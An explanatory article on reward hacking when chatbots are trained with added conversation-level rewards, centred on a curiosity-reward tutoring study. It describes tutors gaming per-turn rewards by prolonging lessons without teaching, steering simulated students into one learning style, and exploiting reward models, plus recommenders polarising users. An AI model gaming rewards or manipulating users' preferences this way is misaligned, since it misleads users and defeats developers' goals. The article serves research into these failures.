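# Reward hacking when chatbots are trained on added conversation rewards: longer conversations, collapse onto one user type, and steering users

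## How added rewards enter chatbot training, and what it means to game them

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a machine-learning system's measured reward without serving the purpose its developers chose that reward for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Many chatbots are trained this way, and some developers add a second reward to the one for answer quality, such as one for learning about the user or receiving a thumbs-up. A chatbot can raise this second reward in ways that do not help the user.

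Suppose a tutor bot starts out not knowing whether a student prefers to learn from stories or from hands-on activities. Its developers reward it for finding out: after every exchange, a second program reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each preference, and the tutor earns points as the estimate becomes more certain. The tutor can earn these points by asking the student and listening, but also by pushing the student toward one preference. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a photosynthesis lesson in which the student, played by a language model, asks for stories and games. The tutor responds with a simulation, then a model plant to build, then more interactive activities, and the student replies, "I'm all for it!" A program that reads only the transcript could well assign a high probability to this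 student preferring hands-on work, which would reward the tutor for talking the student into the tutor's own usual style.

### Training on whole conversations

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and here the policy is the chatbot. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these terms usually apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each new state is the old text with that token added, so nothing outside the model affects it.

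Conversation-level training takes bigger steps, called turns. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) treat a whole message as one action, and the next state is the conversation so far plus that message and the user's reply. The chatbot chooses its message and can only influence the reply, but the final score depends on both. Training therefore favours messages that lead to high-scoring replies, whether or not they do so by being useful.

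Training takes more conversations than most developers can hold with live people, so a second language model, called the simulated user, often plays the human. In Education Dialogue, a task that Lang and colleagues built, a teacher model teaches a student model about a random topic. Wan and colleagues reuse the task and add the student's preferred way of learning to the student's prompt. This preference is the user type, and the teacher model is not given the prompt that contains it.

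The score usually comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two replies or conversations a judge would prefer. In the standard recipe it gives each one a number $r$, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%.

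Lang and colleagues argue that judges should compare complete conversations because single turns are misleading. A chatbot should normally answer a question directly, but if it lacks the information to answer well, asking the user a question may be better. A judge can't tell whether it was until the user has replied and the chatbot has used the reply. So the main reward, the score for what the developer chiefly wants, is given only after the last turn. To work out which messages led to it, the training algorithm uses a value model, which estimates at each turn how much reward is still to come. The algorithm also usually discounts later rewards. Wan and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 per turn and allow at most ten turns in the tutoring task, so a final reward of 1 in a ten-turn conversation counts for about 0.63 at the first turn.

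### Why developers add a second reward

A chatbot learns slowly when its only reward is a single score at the end of a conversation. Wan and colleagues give a simplified version of the problem, in which the bot chooses a few questions from a long list and scores only if it picks every useful one. In their exercise-advice task, 5 of a user's 20 attributes bear on the right recommendation and the bot has five turns for questions, so a bot that asked at random would find the full set in one of every 15,504 conversations on average. The real task is much easier, because two answers are enough for a user with an injury and a language model does not ask at random. Still, the example shows why a developer would rather reward each useful question when the bot asks it. Yang and colleagues find the same motive across language-model training, and they warn that each added reward component gives the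 model something new to exploit.

Another problem is that one reward model usually serves every user. Suppose 70 out of 100 students prefer lessons told as stories. A reward model that can't tell students apart will come to favour story lessons, and a policy can achieve a high average score by telling stories to all 100, even though 30 of them need a different kind of lesson. Wan and colleagues argue that conventional training therefore drifts towards an "average user", and that the high scores available from the majority discourage the policy from exploring what other users need. An added reward for working out the user's type is meant to encourage the policy to ask questions.

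Finally, developers would like to learn from real users. A human or machine judge estimates what users want, whereas a product in use collects hearts, thumbs-ups and return visits from the users themselves at almost no extra cost. But because these signals are reactions to the chatbot, the chatbot can influence them.

### The combined reward

Wan and colleagues write the total reward for turn $t$ in a form that fits other added rewards just as well:

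$$r_t = \alpha_{\text{main}} R^{\text{main}}_t + \alpha_{\text{add}} R^{\text{add}}_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$R^{\text{main}}_t$ is the main reward, zero until the last turn. $R^{\text{add}}_t$ is the added reward, which may arrive at every turn. The two weights $\alpha$ set the exchange rate between them, and a lot hangs on that rate. Imagine one conversation with a good lesson (main reward 0.8) and a little learned about the student (added reward 0.1 in total), and another with a mediocre lesson (0.5) and an added reward of 0.2. At equal weights the good lesson wins, 0.9 to 0.7. At the weights that Wan and colleagues used for tutoring, 1 for the main reward and 9 for the added one, the mediocre lesson wins by 2.3 to 1.7. (The scores in this example are invented. The real ones sit on different scales, and balancing the scales was the purpose of the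 9.)

The last term is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It charges the policy $\pi_\theta$ for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)}$$

The sum runs over the possible messages $y$ in state $s$. A message that has become ten times as likely as before contributes a log-ratio of about 2.3 whenever the policy produces it. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the value in the tutoring experiment, that gives a penalty of 0.023 points. Penalties add up over the turns of a conversation, so wholesale change is penalized heavily, but a few new habits that greatly increase the reward add only a small penalty. The penalty measures only distance from the original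 model, so a bad habit that the model already had adds nothing to it.

### When a raised score counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. The proxy is the reward that the system optimises, and the true reward is what its developers want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal exists.

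This standard is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Practically every added reward is therefore hackable in their sense, so we can't use the label to tell a sensible bonus from a foolish one.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition of reward hacking that is easier to apply. They start from a base policy, such as the chatbot before reinforcement learning, and call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy meets. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The definition also explains the purpose of penalising drift from the base policy, since the correlation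 holds near that policy's behaviour and nobody has checked it elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The usual KL penalty compares only what the trained and base policies choose in each situation, but their theory supports using a penalty that compares how often the two policies reach each situation. This penalty gave better results than the KL penalty in their experiments, which ranged from traffic control to language-model training.

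The base policy is a rather low bar for judging an added reward. A tutor could teach better than it did before training but worse than it would have if trained on the main reward alone. Comparing training with and without the added reward is more informative because it can reveal that loss. In either comparison, the sign of reward hacking is a measured reward that rises while an independent measure of the reward's purpose stalls or falls. If the measured reward doesn't rise, the policy has failed to learn, which isn't reward hacking.

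### The formula, the model and the person

A policy can exploit the formula of the reward, the model that computes it, or the person whose response feeds it.

When the flaw is in the reward formula, every part works as designed, but the design is wrong. The standard example, which Skalse and colleagues retell, is a boat in a racing game that circles forever collecting power-ups because they score points. A chatbot reward that adds a fixed amount for each turn has the same weakness, because more turns earn a higher reward.

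Even when a reward's formula is fine, an input supplied by a trained model may be wrong. Wan and colleagues found this in the version of their tutor that had no added reward. The tutor began proposing a "role-playing video", which the reward model scored highly even though it was neither of the two ways students wanted to learn. This shows that main rewards can be hacked too, and an added reward that relies on its own model introduces a second set of errors for the chatbot to exploit.

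Influencing the user differs from other ways of gaming a reward because the measurement can be perfectly accurate. *REALab* (2020), a framework for studying tampering, describes a personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback. Actions that the user would have rejected at the start may earn approval once the assistant has influenced the user. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms sway their users' emotions to collect more likes, which they qualify with "if true". *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) provides firmer evidence from a simulation. A learning algorithm that recommended political content consistently learned to polarise its users early on, because polarised users accepted later recommendations more reliably. The experiment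 shows that an ordinary algorithm can find this strategy, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how much real readers' views would shift.

The distinction matters mostly because the repairs differ. A developer can rewrite a formula, and can retrain a model or check it against known answers. These repairs don't help much if the user's preference really has changed by the time anyone measures it. Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming a reward and tampering with it "somewhat imprecise", and the tutor from the beginning is a borderline case. The student may still prefer stories and only be agreeing out of politeness, which would mean the tutor has led a model to a wrong estimate of that preference. But if the student has come to prefer building plants, the tutor has changed the preference itself.

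A recent taxonomy, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), sorts hacks into four levels, from surface features such as wordiness up to interference with tools and tests. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, lists five forms: gaming of output style, sycophancy, gaming of evaluations, tampering with the reward, and deception. Both cover chatbots that agree with their users too readily, but neither has a category for chatbots that change what their users want, which conversation-level training makes possible.

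### Earlier added rewards

Added rewards are older than today's chatbots. Researchers who trained agents in games and simulated worlds often faced tasks where points were so rare that an agent exploring at random might never score. They added curiosity bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching new situations or learning something. VIME, a 2016 method by Houthooft and colleagues, rewarded an agent for reducing the uncertainty in its model of how the world responds to its actions. Wan and colleagues apply this idea to dialogue, reasoning that the user is the chatbot's world. The step is natural, but a student's answers depend on how the tutor asks, unlike a maze's layout, which stays the same however the agent explores it.

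Dialogue researchers had meanwhile been writing rewards by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a model on film and television subtitles, then let two copies talk to each other. Their reward had three parts. The first (weight 0.25) penalised messages likely to draw a dull reply, using a list of eight dull replies such as "I have no idea". The second (0.25) penalised messages that resembled the same speaker's previous one, and the third (0.5) rewarded messages that fitted the preceding turns. Simulated conversations averaged 4.48 turns, up from 2.68 with the plain model. Human judges preferred the new system's conversations to a stronger baseline's in 72% of comparisons and preferred the baseline's in 12%. The judges saw five-turn conversations from both systems, so they were not judging length.

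The formula also had gaps. Some pairs of bots asked each other's name and age in a loop. The penalty covered only consecutive messages from one speaker, so a bot could avoid it by alternating between two lines. The older systems also looped, so training may simply have failed to stop it. Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that real rewards from humans would be better.

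Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried something close to that in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They based their rewards on people's reactions in recorded chats, including the sentiment of their messages, their laughter, how many words they typed and how long they stayed. They combined these signals into a weighted total and trained with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question at every turn and filled each message to the 30-token limit.

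## A reward paid at every turn: the curiosity-reward study and longer conversations

Jaques and colleagues based their rewards on reactions visible in a chat log, such as laughter or the number of words typed. Six years later, Jaques co-wrote the curiosity-reward study, which rewarded a chatbot for how well it had got to know its user. Wan and colleagues call the method CURIO, short for Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective. They posted the paper in April 2025 and revised it in July, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted it for its main track that year. The April and July versions give different figures for the same comparisons.

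### Four models in the loop

Training involves four language models, but only the policy, which acts as the tutor or adviser, learns. The environment model plays the user. The reward model reads the finished conversation and supplies the main reward, and the user model reads the conversation after every exchange and gives a probability for each user type. According to *deepmind curio*, Silva's commentary on the study, the user model is Gemma 7B and the other three are Gemma 2B (2B means about two billion parameters). Both sizes come from Google's family of small open models and are much smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots.

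After an exchange, the user model might assign a 90% probability that the student prefers stories and 10% that the student prefers hands-on activities. A formula converts these probabilities into points for the tutor. After the reward model adds its score at the end of the conversation, the learning algorithm adjusts the tutor and leaves the other three models unchanged.

In theory the belief $b_t$ after turn $t$ should follow Bayes' rule:

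$$b_t(u) \propto P(\text{reply}_t \mid \text{conversation so far},\, \text{message}_t,\, u)\; b_{t-1}(u)$$

The update multiplies the old probability of each type $u$ by the chance that a user of that type would give this reply to this message. How much the probabilities change therefore depends heavily on the tutor's message. Suppose that a student who likes hands-on work accepts an offer of a hands-on activity 90% of the time, and a student who prefers stories accepts it 80% of the time out of politeness. Starting from even odds, an acceptance should raise the probability of "hands-on" only to 53%. An open question is much more informative. If students who prefer stories answer it with "stories" 90% of the time and the others do so 10% of the time, that answer raises the probability of "stories" from even odds to 90%.

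Wan and colleagues prompt Gemma 7B for the probabilities rather than calculating them. They assume that it makes the best possible use of the transcript, which is a strong assumption about a small model. If Gemma treats a polite "sounds great!" as sincere, its probability will be far above 53%, and the tutor will be rewarded for an offer that revealed almost nothing.

### A lesson and a consultation

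The first task is Education Dialogue, which Lior Shani, Oran Lang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each simulated student learns best through either stories or hands-on activities, and this learning style is drawn at random for each training conversation. A lesson lasts at most ten turns. The main reward comes from Shani, Lang and colleagues' reward model, which was trained on comparisons between whole lessons, judged by a written definition of effective learning. The reward model has no access to the student's learning style, so a lively hands-on lesson can score well even if the student asked for a story.

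Wan and colleagues built the second task, Exercise Recommendation. The chatbot is a health adviser that must choose one of eight exercise strategies for a new user. Each user has 20 attributes, including age, occupation, personality, hobbies and physical limitations. A fixed rule uses five of these attributes to determine the right strategy. For example, it might prescribe a team sport for someone outgoing who likes being outdoors. The other 15 don't affect the right choice, so asking about them doesn't help the adviser. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, wrote a backstory for each user, and the environment model answers in keeping with it. There are 800 users for training and 200 for testing, and a consultation lasts at most six turns. The adviser earns the main reward only if its recommendation matches the rule.

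In the exercise task, the user type is the correct strategy, so identifying the type more or less gives the chatbot the right answer. The added reward and the main reward therefore encourage the same behavior. In the tutoring task, the type is only one part of what makes a lesson good, so a tutor can be certain that a student likes stories and still teach the student nothing.

### Six formulas for the added reward

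The study compares six formulas for turning a belief $b$ into points. Here $u^*$ is the user's true type, $N$ is the number of types, and $H(b) = -\sum_u b(u)\log b(u)$ is the entropy of the belief. Entropy measures uncertainty, from zero when one type has all the probability to $\log N$ when all types are equally likely. The last two columns apply each formula to a student with two possible types. The probability of the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during the turn in the first of these columns and stays at 0.9 in the second.

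| Added reward | What earns points | Formula for turn $t$ | Rise from 0.5 to 0.9 | Stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A high probability for the true type | $b_t(u^*) - 1/N$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy difference | A rise in that probability | $b_t(u^*) - b_{t-1}(u^*)$ | 0.40 | 0 |
| Log-accuracy difference | A rise in its logarithm | $\log b_t(u^*) - \log b_{t-1}(u^*)$ | 0.59 | 0 |
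| Entropy | Certainty about any type | $\log N - H(b_t)$ | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Entropy difference | A rise in certainty | $H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)$ | 0.37 | 0 |
| Information gain | Any change of belief | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_t \,\Vert\, b_{t-1})$ | 0.37 | 0 |

(The July version also multiplies the newer value in each difference by the discount factor of 0.95. With that factor, a turn that leaves the accuracy unchanged costs the tutor slightly more than nothing.)

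The three accuracy rewards are grounded, meaning that calculating them requires knowing the user's true type. The developer knows a simulated user's type from having written it into the prompt. Silva points out that requiring this label fits poorly with the aim of personalizing a chatbot without labelled data on its users. The entropy rewards and information gain can be calculated without the label.

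Accuracy and Entropy are also the only two rewards in the table that the chatbot keeps receiving after the belief stops changing. A developer might well choose Accuracy because it is simple, since it only measures how accurate the user model is about this person at each turn.

### Results for the exercise adviser

Before reinforcement learning, the adviser recommended the right strategy to 54.0% of the test users. Training on the main reward alone raised this to 68.5%. The versions trained with an added reward other than information gain reached between 82.0% and 87.5%.

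Each of the 200 test users counts for half a percentage point, so the best and worst of those versions differ by eleven users. For a model with a true success rate of 85%, the random choice of test users gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. For the gap between two such models, the standard error is about 3.6 points. Gaps of two or three points are therefore noise, and these results can't establish which added reward is best. The gap between 68.5% and 82.0% is more than three standard errors, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test users, although a second training run might have given somewhat different results.

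The best version may also have been close to the highest success rate the task allows. In the April version of the paper, Wan and colleagues tested a scripted adviser that used a decision tree to pick the most useful question at each step, and it succeeded 88% of the time. The task itself may have caused some of the remaining failures, for example when simulated users gave answers that didn't quite fit their profiles.

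Wan and colleagues also found that the adviser trained on the main reward alone did markedly worse with new users than with its training users. They suspect that it memorised links between superficial details and strategies. With only 800 training users, a particular hobby might happen to go with swimming, and an adviser that learned this coincidence would score well with those users but not with new ones. An adviser rewarded for sharpening the user model's belief has more incentive to ask about injuries. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the results and is the study's best argument for rewarding curiosity.

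The success rate does not account for the length of the consultation, so an adviser that always used all six turns would not score lower for doing so. This task could therefore hardly have exposed a chatbot that was prolonging conversations unnecessarily, though the tutoring task could.

### What an extra turn is worth

Suppose that the tutor asks about learning styles in its first message, and that the user model gives the true type a probability of 0.9 from then on. The Accuracy reward pays 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 at every turn. A five-turn lesson earns 2.0 and a ten-turn lesson earns 4.0, although the tutor learned everything it was going to learn in the first exchange. The accuracy difference pays 0.4 for the first turn and nothing after that, so the total is 0.4 at either length. (This is a simple case of potential-based shaping, in which the payments cancel along the way.)

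The Accuracy reward does usefully encourage the tutor to ask early, because a tutor that identifies the user's type at the first turn is rewarded on two more turns than one that takes until the third. But once it has asked, it can earn more only by keeping the conversation going.

The KL penalty was too small to offset the added reward. With that reward's weight of 9, an idle turn earned the tutor 3.6 points, while the penalty for a message that training had made ten times as likely was about 0.023 points. Discounting favored shorter lessons somewhat, because a longer lesson delayed the main reward. Seen from the first turn, a main reward at the fifth turn counted for 81% of its value, and at the tenth turn for 63%. But the extra five turns added 12.6 points even after discounting, so the main reward would have had to be about 68 points before the delay alone outweighed them.

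A long lesson might also lose points for being worse, but it would have to become extraordinarily bad to lose 12.6. On the usual scale for reward models, a two-point lead already means that a judge prefers the higher-scoring conversation 88% of the time.

The tutor can learn to prolong lessons without planning ahead or understanding its reward. During training, some lessons run long by chance. The tutor earns more points in these lessons, so the algorithm makes the messages in them more likely.

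### Stories without a lesson

A graph in the April version follows two tutors over 50,000 training steps, one trained with Accuracy and one with the log-accuracy difference. It shows the average number of turns and the share of lessons that ended before the ten-turn limit. Wan and colleagues report that the Accuracy tutor came to prolong its lessons during training, whereas the other tutor learned that extra turns brought no extra reward. The second reward both takes a difference and uses a logarithm, so the graph alone can't prove that taking the difference helped. It very likely did, because rewarding the logarithm of accuracy at every turn would encourage the same stalling.

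The number of turns grew, although Silva's commentary says that the "responses" got longer. Several of the tutor's printed messages stop mid-sentence, apparently at a length limit, so there was little room for longer ones.

The transcripts show the problem better than the graph does. In a lesson on photosynthesis, the Accuracy tutor builds a story for the student, adds to it turn after turn, and never explains photosynthesis. Another lesson, in the April version, starts well. The tutor asks how the student learns best, and the student likes stories and games. The tutor proposes tales about animals who are bookworms and travel through time. In its next messages it gives the series a title, names one of the heroes Harry, and adds book-themed powers. The student says, "I'm starting to get it," but it is hard to tell what the tutor has taught.

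Each of these messages helps the tutor's score. When a student cheers for another story, they look even more like a student who loves stories, which keeps the user model's probability high and earns the tutor another reward. A message about chlorophyll would give the user model no new information about the student and would bring the lesson closer to its end.

The log-accuracy difference did not necessarily produce good teaching. The April version also prints one of that tutor's lessons, on the circulatory system. The tutor first offers a hands-on activity, and the student replies that stories or games work better. The tutor then asks how the student likes to learn, gets the same answer, and introduces a superhero who travels through the body and discovers "a secret about the heart", which the tutor never reveals. The lesson ends after seven exchanges, with the student "ready" but told nothing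 about what blood does. The main difference between the two transcripts is that the second lesson ends, though two examples are thin evidence.

The simulated student contributes to the stalling. Silva observes that it goes along with whatever the tutor suggests, much as a language model would and a real person might not. A child who had come to learn about the heart could get bored or ask when the lesson was going to start, and either reaction would reduce the reward the tutor gets from stalling. The study therefore shows that the reward encourages stalling with a patient user, but simulated users can't show how much stalling real users would tolerate.

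### Better personalization, worse lessons

Wan and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge pairs of conversations, one from each tutor. It chose the conversation that was better tailored to the student's preference and, separately, the one that was better overall. The table shows the share of comparisons that each accuracy-based tutor won against the baseline, the tutor trained on the main reward alone. A share of 50% would mean that the two tutors were equally good.

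| Added reward | Personalization, July | Personalization, April | Quality, July | Quality, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 63% | 12.7% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy difference | 57% | 75.25% | 28% | 40.25% |
| Log-accuracy difference | 76% | 74% | 54% | 57.5% |

In the July version, the Accuracy tutor personalizes its lessons the most of the three tutors and teaches by far the worst. It does both because it earns points for every turn at which a reader of the transcript can tell the student's type, and the surest way to earn them is to fill every message with material for that type. If the student likes stories, the tutor fills the lesson with them, and a judge finds that the lesson suits the student. But when the same judge is asked about the quality of the lesson, it prefers the baseline seven times out of eight.

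Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the purpose of the added reward. If the purpose was for the tutor to learn what students like, the reward worked very well. But the developers wanted the tutor to learn this so that it could adapt its lessons better, and by the quality measure the lessons got much worse while the measured reward went up. An evaluation of personalization alone would have ranked this tutor first.

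The quality comparison favours the baseline. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model used to train it had learned from judgments made with the same prompt that the quality judge later used. This may explain why the other tutors lost a few points, but it hardly explains a score of 12.7%, since the same judge rated the log-accuracy tutor level with the baseline or slightly ahead.

The choice of training snapshots also affects the published scores. According to the April version, Wan and colleagues took the several snapshots of each tutor that had the highest added reward, then kept the one with the best conversation quality. The first step favours snapshots that have learned to exploit the added reward. The second works against this, so the published scores come from the higher-quality snapshots among those with a high added reward.

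The weight of 9, used for every added reward, is a more serious complication. Over ten turns with two types, the Accuracy reward can total at most 10 × 0.5 × 9 = 45 points, compared with 4.5 for the accuracy difference and about 6.2 for the log-accuracy difference. So the Accuracy tutor's added reward grew with length and was also up to ten times as large as the others, and either property could have made it outweigh the main reward. A smaller weight might have preserved some of the quality, but the tutor would still have had a reason to stall, because an idle turn would still have earned some reward.

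The accuracy-difference reward gives nothing for idle turns and its total is small, yet the tutor trained on it won only 28% of the quality comparisons in July and 40.25% in April. Removing the incentive to prolong the lesson was not enough to preserve quality. A weaker reward that let the main reward dominate can't explain the log-accuracy tutor's better result either, because the logarithmic reward is larger for the same rise in accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9.

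One possible explanation is that the logarithm penalizes large mistakes more heavily. If the probability of the true type falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the accuracy difference subtracts 0.4 points, the same amount it adds for a rise to 0.9. The log-accuracy difference subtracts 1.6 points for the fall and adds only 0.59 for the rise. This gives the tutor a much stronger incentive to avoid badly misreading any student, which might make it listen more carefully. This is only a guess, and testing it would require an experiment that varied the formula and the size of the reward separately.

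The results changed enough between versions that single figures should be treated with caution. In April the accuracy-difference tutor beat the baseline on personalization more often than the Accuracy tutor did, and in July the order was reversed. All the April percentages are multiples of 0.25, as they would be if each came from 400 comparisons. The standard error would then be at most 2.5 points, so the Accuracy tutor's jump from 63% to 92% can't be sampling noise. Something in the training or the judging must have changed. If the July figures also came from 400 comparisons each, the log-accuracy tutor's 54% on quality is compatible with a tie. The project page calls that tutor's quality significantly higher than the baseline's, which the July figure doesn't support.

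In both versions, all three added rewards improved personalization, and all but the log-accuracy difference damaged quality. In April the judge also compared the tutors with one another and preferred the log-accuracy tutor's lessons to the Accuracy tutor's 81% of the time.

In the April version, the accuracy-difference reward lowered the tutor's quality but did teach it to ask about learning styles. After about 10,000 training steps, the tutor had learned to ask in its first message, while the baseline never learned to. The user model could still guess a student's type from the baseline's lessons somewhat better than chance, mostly because some students mentioned their preference unasked.

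A single language model, Gemini, gave all the scores in the table. Its scores may differ from those teachers and students would give, and no student in the study took a test on photosynthesis afterwards. The Accuracy tutor's low score is still believable because the transcripts clearly show the reason for it, but only Gemini's scores support the finer distinctions.

### Averaging the payments or stopping them early

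If the problem with Accuracy is that its rewards add up over a conversation, a developer could average them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes multi-turn training of this kind with simulated users. A reward model scores each of the chatbot's replies given the conversation so far, and the reward for the whole conversation is the mean of the scores, so ten replies of a given quality get no more reward than five replies of the same quality.

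The chatbot still exploited the reward model. It put several questions in one message and framed its questions as sets of options, as the same kind of model also did when trained on single replies. Averaging removes the extra reward for length alone, but it doesn't correct a reward model that overrates certain kinds of message.

Averaging the Accuracy reward over turns would have greatly weakened the incentive for longer conversations, but would not have removed it. Suppose the first turn earns no reward, because the tutor has only said hello, and every later turn earns 0.4. The average is 0.32 over five turns and 0.36 over ten, because the first turn counts for less in a longer lesson.

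Another option is to stop giving the reward after the opening turns. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) adds a small curiosity bonus in the early turns of a health-coaching chat. The coach earns it by reducing uncertainty about the user's type, which combines health literacy with confidence in one's own abilities. The bonus supplements the rewards for satisfying the user and for using the software tools correctly. If the Accuracy reward stopped after the second turn, the tutor in the example could earn at most 0.8 points, however long the lesson lasted.

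After the cut-off, the chatbot gets no reward for what it finds out. This hardly matters for a tutor with two types of student, because one good question is enough to tell them apart. But the exercise adviser may need all five of its questions to find the right strategy, and a two-turn cut-off would leave the last three unrewarded.

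## Rewards for certainty: treating every user as one type, and steering users into it

The accuracy rewards require a label that real users don't come with. A reward for certainty needs no label, because the developer checks only how confident the user model is and takes high confidence as a sign that the chatbot has found something out. Wan and colleagues tried three such rewards: entropy, entropy difference and information gain. In the tutoring task, all three produced tutors that failed at least half of their students.

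### Certainty about the wrong type

Take a student who likes stories, and a user model that starts at even odds. One tutor asks how the student likes to learn, the student answers, and the belief moves to 0.9 for stories. The Entropy reward for that belief, in natural logarithms, is

$$\ln 2 - H(0.9,\ 0.1) = 0.693 - 0.325 \approx 0.37$$

Another tutor offers one hands-on activity after another, without asking what the student prefers, until the student cheers for them. The belief that the student prefers hands-on learning rises to 0.98, and the reward is $0.693 - 0.098 \approx 0.60$. This tutor got the student wrong, yet its reward is about 60% higher, because entropy measures only how lopsided the probabilities are. Swapping the labels "stories" and "hands-on" would leave the entropy unchanged.

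A grounded reward checks the belief against the true type, so it tells the two tutors apart:

| Added reward | Asks: 0.9 for stories | Steers: 0.98 for hands-on |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, entropy difference, information gain | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy, accuracy difference | 0.40 | −0.48 |
| Log-accuracy difference | 0.59 | −3.22 |

(The three ungrounded rewards agree here only because the belief starts at even odds. They come apart later in the conversation.)

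Rewarding certainty is still a reasonable idea in theory. Consider all the conversations that lead the user model to some belief $b$, and let $q(u)$ be the share of them in which the user really is of type $u$. Up to a constant, a reward for the logarithm of accuracy and a reward for certainty average

$$\sum_u q(u)\log b(u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_u b(u)\log b(u)$$

respectively. If the user model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right 98% of the time when it gives a probability of 98%, then $q = b$ and the two averages are equal. The developer could then leave out the label and lose nothing.

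Training can destroy that calibration. Suppose the tutor learns to steer every student until the user model assigns a probability of 0.98 to hands-on learning, while half of the students really prefer stories. The certainty average is −0.10 and the grounded average is −1.97. A user model that stayed at even odds would score −0.69 on both. The certainty score makes the tutor appear to have learned a great deal about its students, but the grounded score shows that the user model is much worse informed than a coin toss. Even a user model that was well calibrated on the untrained tutor's conversations might fail this way, because those conversations would contain few examples of a tutor pressing its own preference on a student.

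The reward doesn't favour hands-on learning over stories. Steering every student to 0.98 for stories would earn the same 0.60, and so would bringing each student to 0.98 for the right type. But a tutor that treats everyone alike has to learn only one behaviour, which it can start in its first message, while a tutor that follows the student has to ask, wait for the answer and then choose between two ways of teaching. If hands-on offers happen to produce slightly more confident beliefs early in training, the algorithm makes them more common, and the tutor gets less practice at anything else. The untrained tutor may have already leaned towards activities, or the simulated students may have accepted them more readily, and either would be enough to make training favour hands-on learning.

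### Every hands-on learner won, every story-lover lost

That is how both entropy rewards turned out. The table gives the share of personalization comparisons that each tutor won against the baseline.

| Added reward | Students who like stories | Students who like hands-on work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Entropy difference | 0% | 96% | 48% |

A developer who saw only the averages, 50% and 48%, would conclude that the added reward had made no difference to personalization, and might try a larger weight. The average also depends on who the students are. In a school where 90 out of 100 students liked hands-on work, the same Entropy tutor would win 90% of its comparisons and appear to personalize very well, close to the 92% that the Accuracy tutor reached in the July version of the study.

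To find the failure, a developer has to split the scores by true type, and that requires the label that the ungrounded rewards do without. So the developers most likely to choose a certainty reward, those with no record of what their users really prefer, are also the least able to notice this result. (They could still notice that the user model had begun to classify nearly everyone as the same type, which would be suspicious in itself.)

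Scores of exactly 0% and 100% also reflect the baseline tutor, which had drifted into its "role-playing video", a mix of story and activity. A judge would find that mix better for a story-lover than a purely hands-on lesson, and worse for a hands-on learner. Against a baseline that switched between stories and activities at random, the Entropy tutor would probably have won some comparisons with story-lovers and lost some with hands-on learners. The 0% therefore shows that the tutor consistently gave story-lovers the worse of the two lessons, but it doesn't measure how bad those lessons were.

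The baseline also gave its students one merged style, without any added reward, so uniform treatment alone doesn't prove that a certainty reward caused it. The certainty rewards probably changed which uniform treatment the tutor settled on. Enthusiasm for a role-playing video is ambiguous evidence of a student's taste, so a user model with only this evidence should stay near even odds, where the Entropy reward is zero. A tutor can get more reward by moving from this middle style to either extreme.

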